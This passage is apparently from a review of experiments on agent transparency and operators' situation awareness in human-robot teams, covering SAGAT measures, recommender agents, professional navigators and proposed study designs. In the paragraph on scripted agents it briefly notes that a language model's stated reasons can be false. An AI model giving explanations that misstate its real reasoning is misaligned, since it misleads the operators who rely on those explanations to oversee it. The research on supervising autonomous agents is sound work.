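Researchers measured awareness in nine of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, and in only one of the five studies that Bhaskara examined. The nine measured different things, with some using SAGAT and others using self-ratings or confidence. One experiment used both SAGAT and SART, and found a benefit only with SAGAT.

Mercado's participants may have made better choices without understanding the mission any better. For example, if the commander wants the fastest vehicle and the screen shows that fog may slow the boat in Plan A, an operator can reject the plan by comparing those two pieces of information. She may still not know where the boat is, which other vehicles are short of fuel, or that someone is approaching the gate.

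Awareness can also improve without affecting decisions. People who watched the squad robot became better at predicting its state, but they had no control over it, so the experiment could not show whether they would have stopped it in time if its battery had been about to fail.

A more informative experiment would measure awareness and decisions in the same people. Researchers could pause the task shortly before a recommendation appears and ask participants about the agent, the other vehicles and the surroundings. If transparency works by improving awareness, people who answer more accurately should make better decisions, particularly when the answers are relevant to the choice. If decisions improve but the answers don't, the display is probably helping people check advice in some other way, which may be enough for the job.

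One experiment in the 2022 review came closer to testing awareness of the mission. In a simulation of a helicopter working with unmanned aircraft, participants answered SAGAT questions about mission planning and system management more accurately when the display showed the agent's reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

Bhaskara also recommends measuring whether operators' mental models improve. One way would be to remove the explanations after an hour and ask operators to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Those who have learned how the agent works should still predict well, while those who only read its messages would have little basis for a prediction.

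### From simulated missions to working robots

Twelve of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review used non-experts, mainly students and members of the public, and only four used experts. Students may read every message because it is new to them, whereas an experienced operator might quickly see which ones to ignore.

The evidence from professionals is encouraging but limited. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance, but not workload, in this kind of work. The nuclear experiments also involved professionals, and their mixed results suggest that a poorly placed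 display can cause problems even for experts.

Sessions are also short. The 2024 Australian experiment lasted two hours, including training, and participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right. Outside the laboratory, operators may work with the same robot for months and rarely get such clear feedback. They could learn to use its explanations better or stop reading them, and researchers cannot tell which from a two-hour session.

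The agents also fail far more often than a useful robot should. The Recommender was wrong in 50 of 200 missions, which gave participants a strong reason to check it. The operator of a robot that made one bad decision in 200 would have much less reason to read the explanation on the one occasion when it mattered, as Gegoff's results for reliable advice suggest.

Many of the agents also follow scripts. Boyce's squad robot moved along a fixed path, and the information supporting the recommendations in Mercado's study was always accurate. Even when the Recommender made mistakes, its calculations showed them accurately. The benefits found with accurate explanations may shrink or reverse when an agent's stated reasons are sometimes false, as a language model's can be.

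Using a physical robot adds noise, delay and danger to an experiment but does not make it a test of transparency. The 2026 comparison of augmented reality glasses and phones used a real four-legged robot but gave both groups the same information about it. To test transparency, researchers would need to keep the robot and display the same and vary whether operators saw the robot's plans, reasons or predictions.

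An experiment could test whether operators still read the reasons a robot gives for its actions after hours of not needing to. Trained operators would work with a reliable robot for a day and then face one serious failure. Because each operator would face only one surprise, the researchers would need many operators or would have to combine results from several sites.
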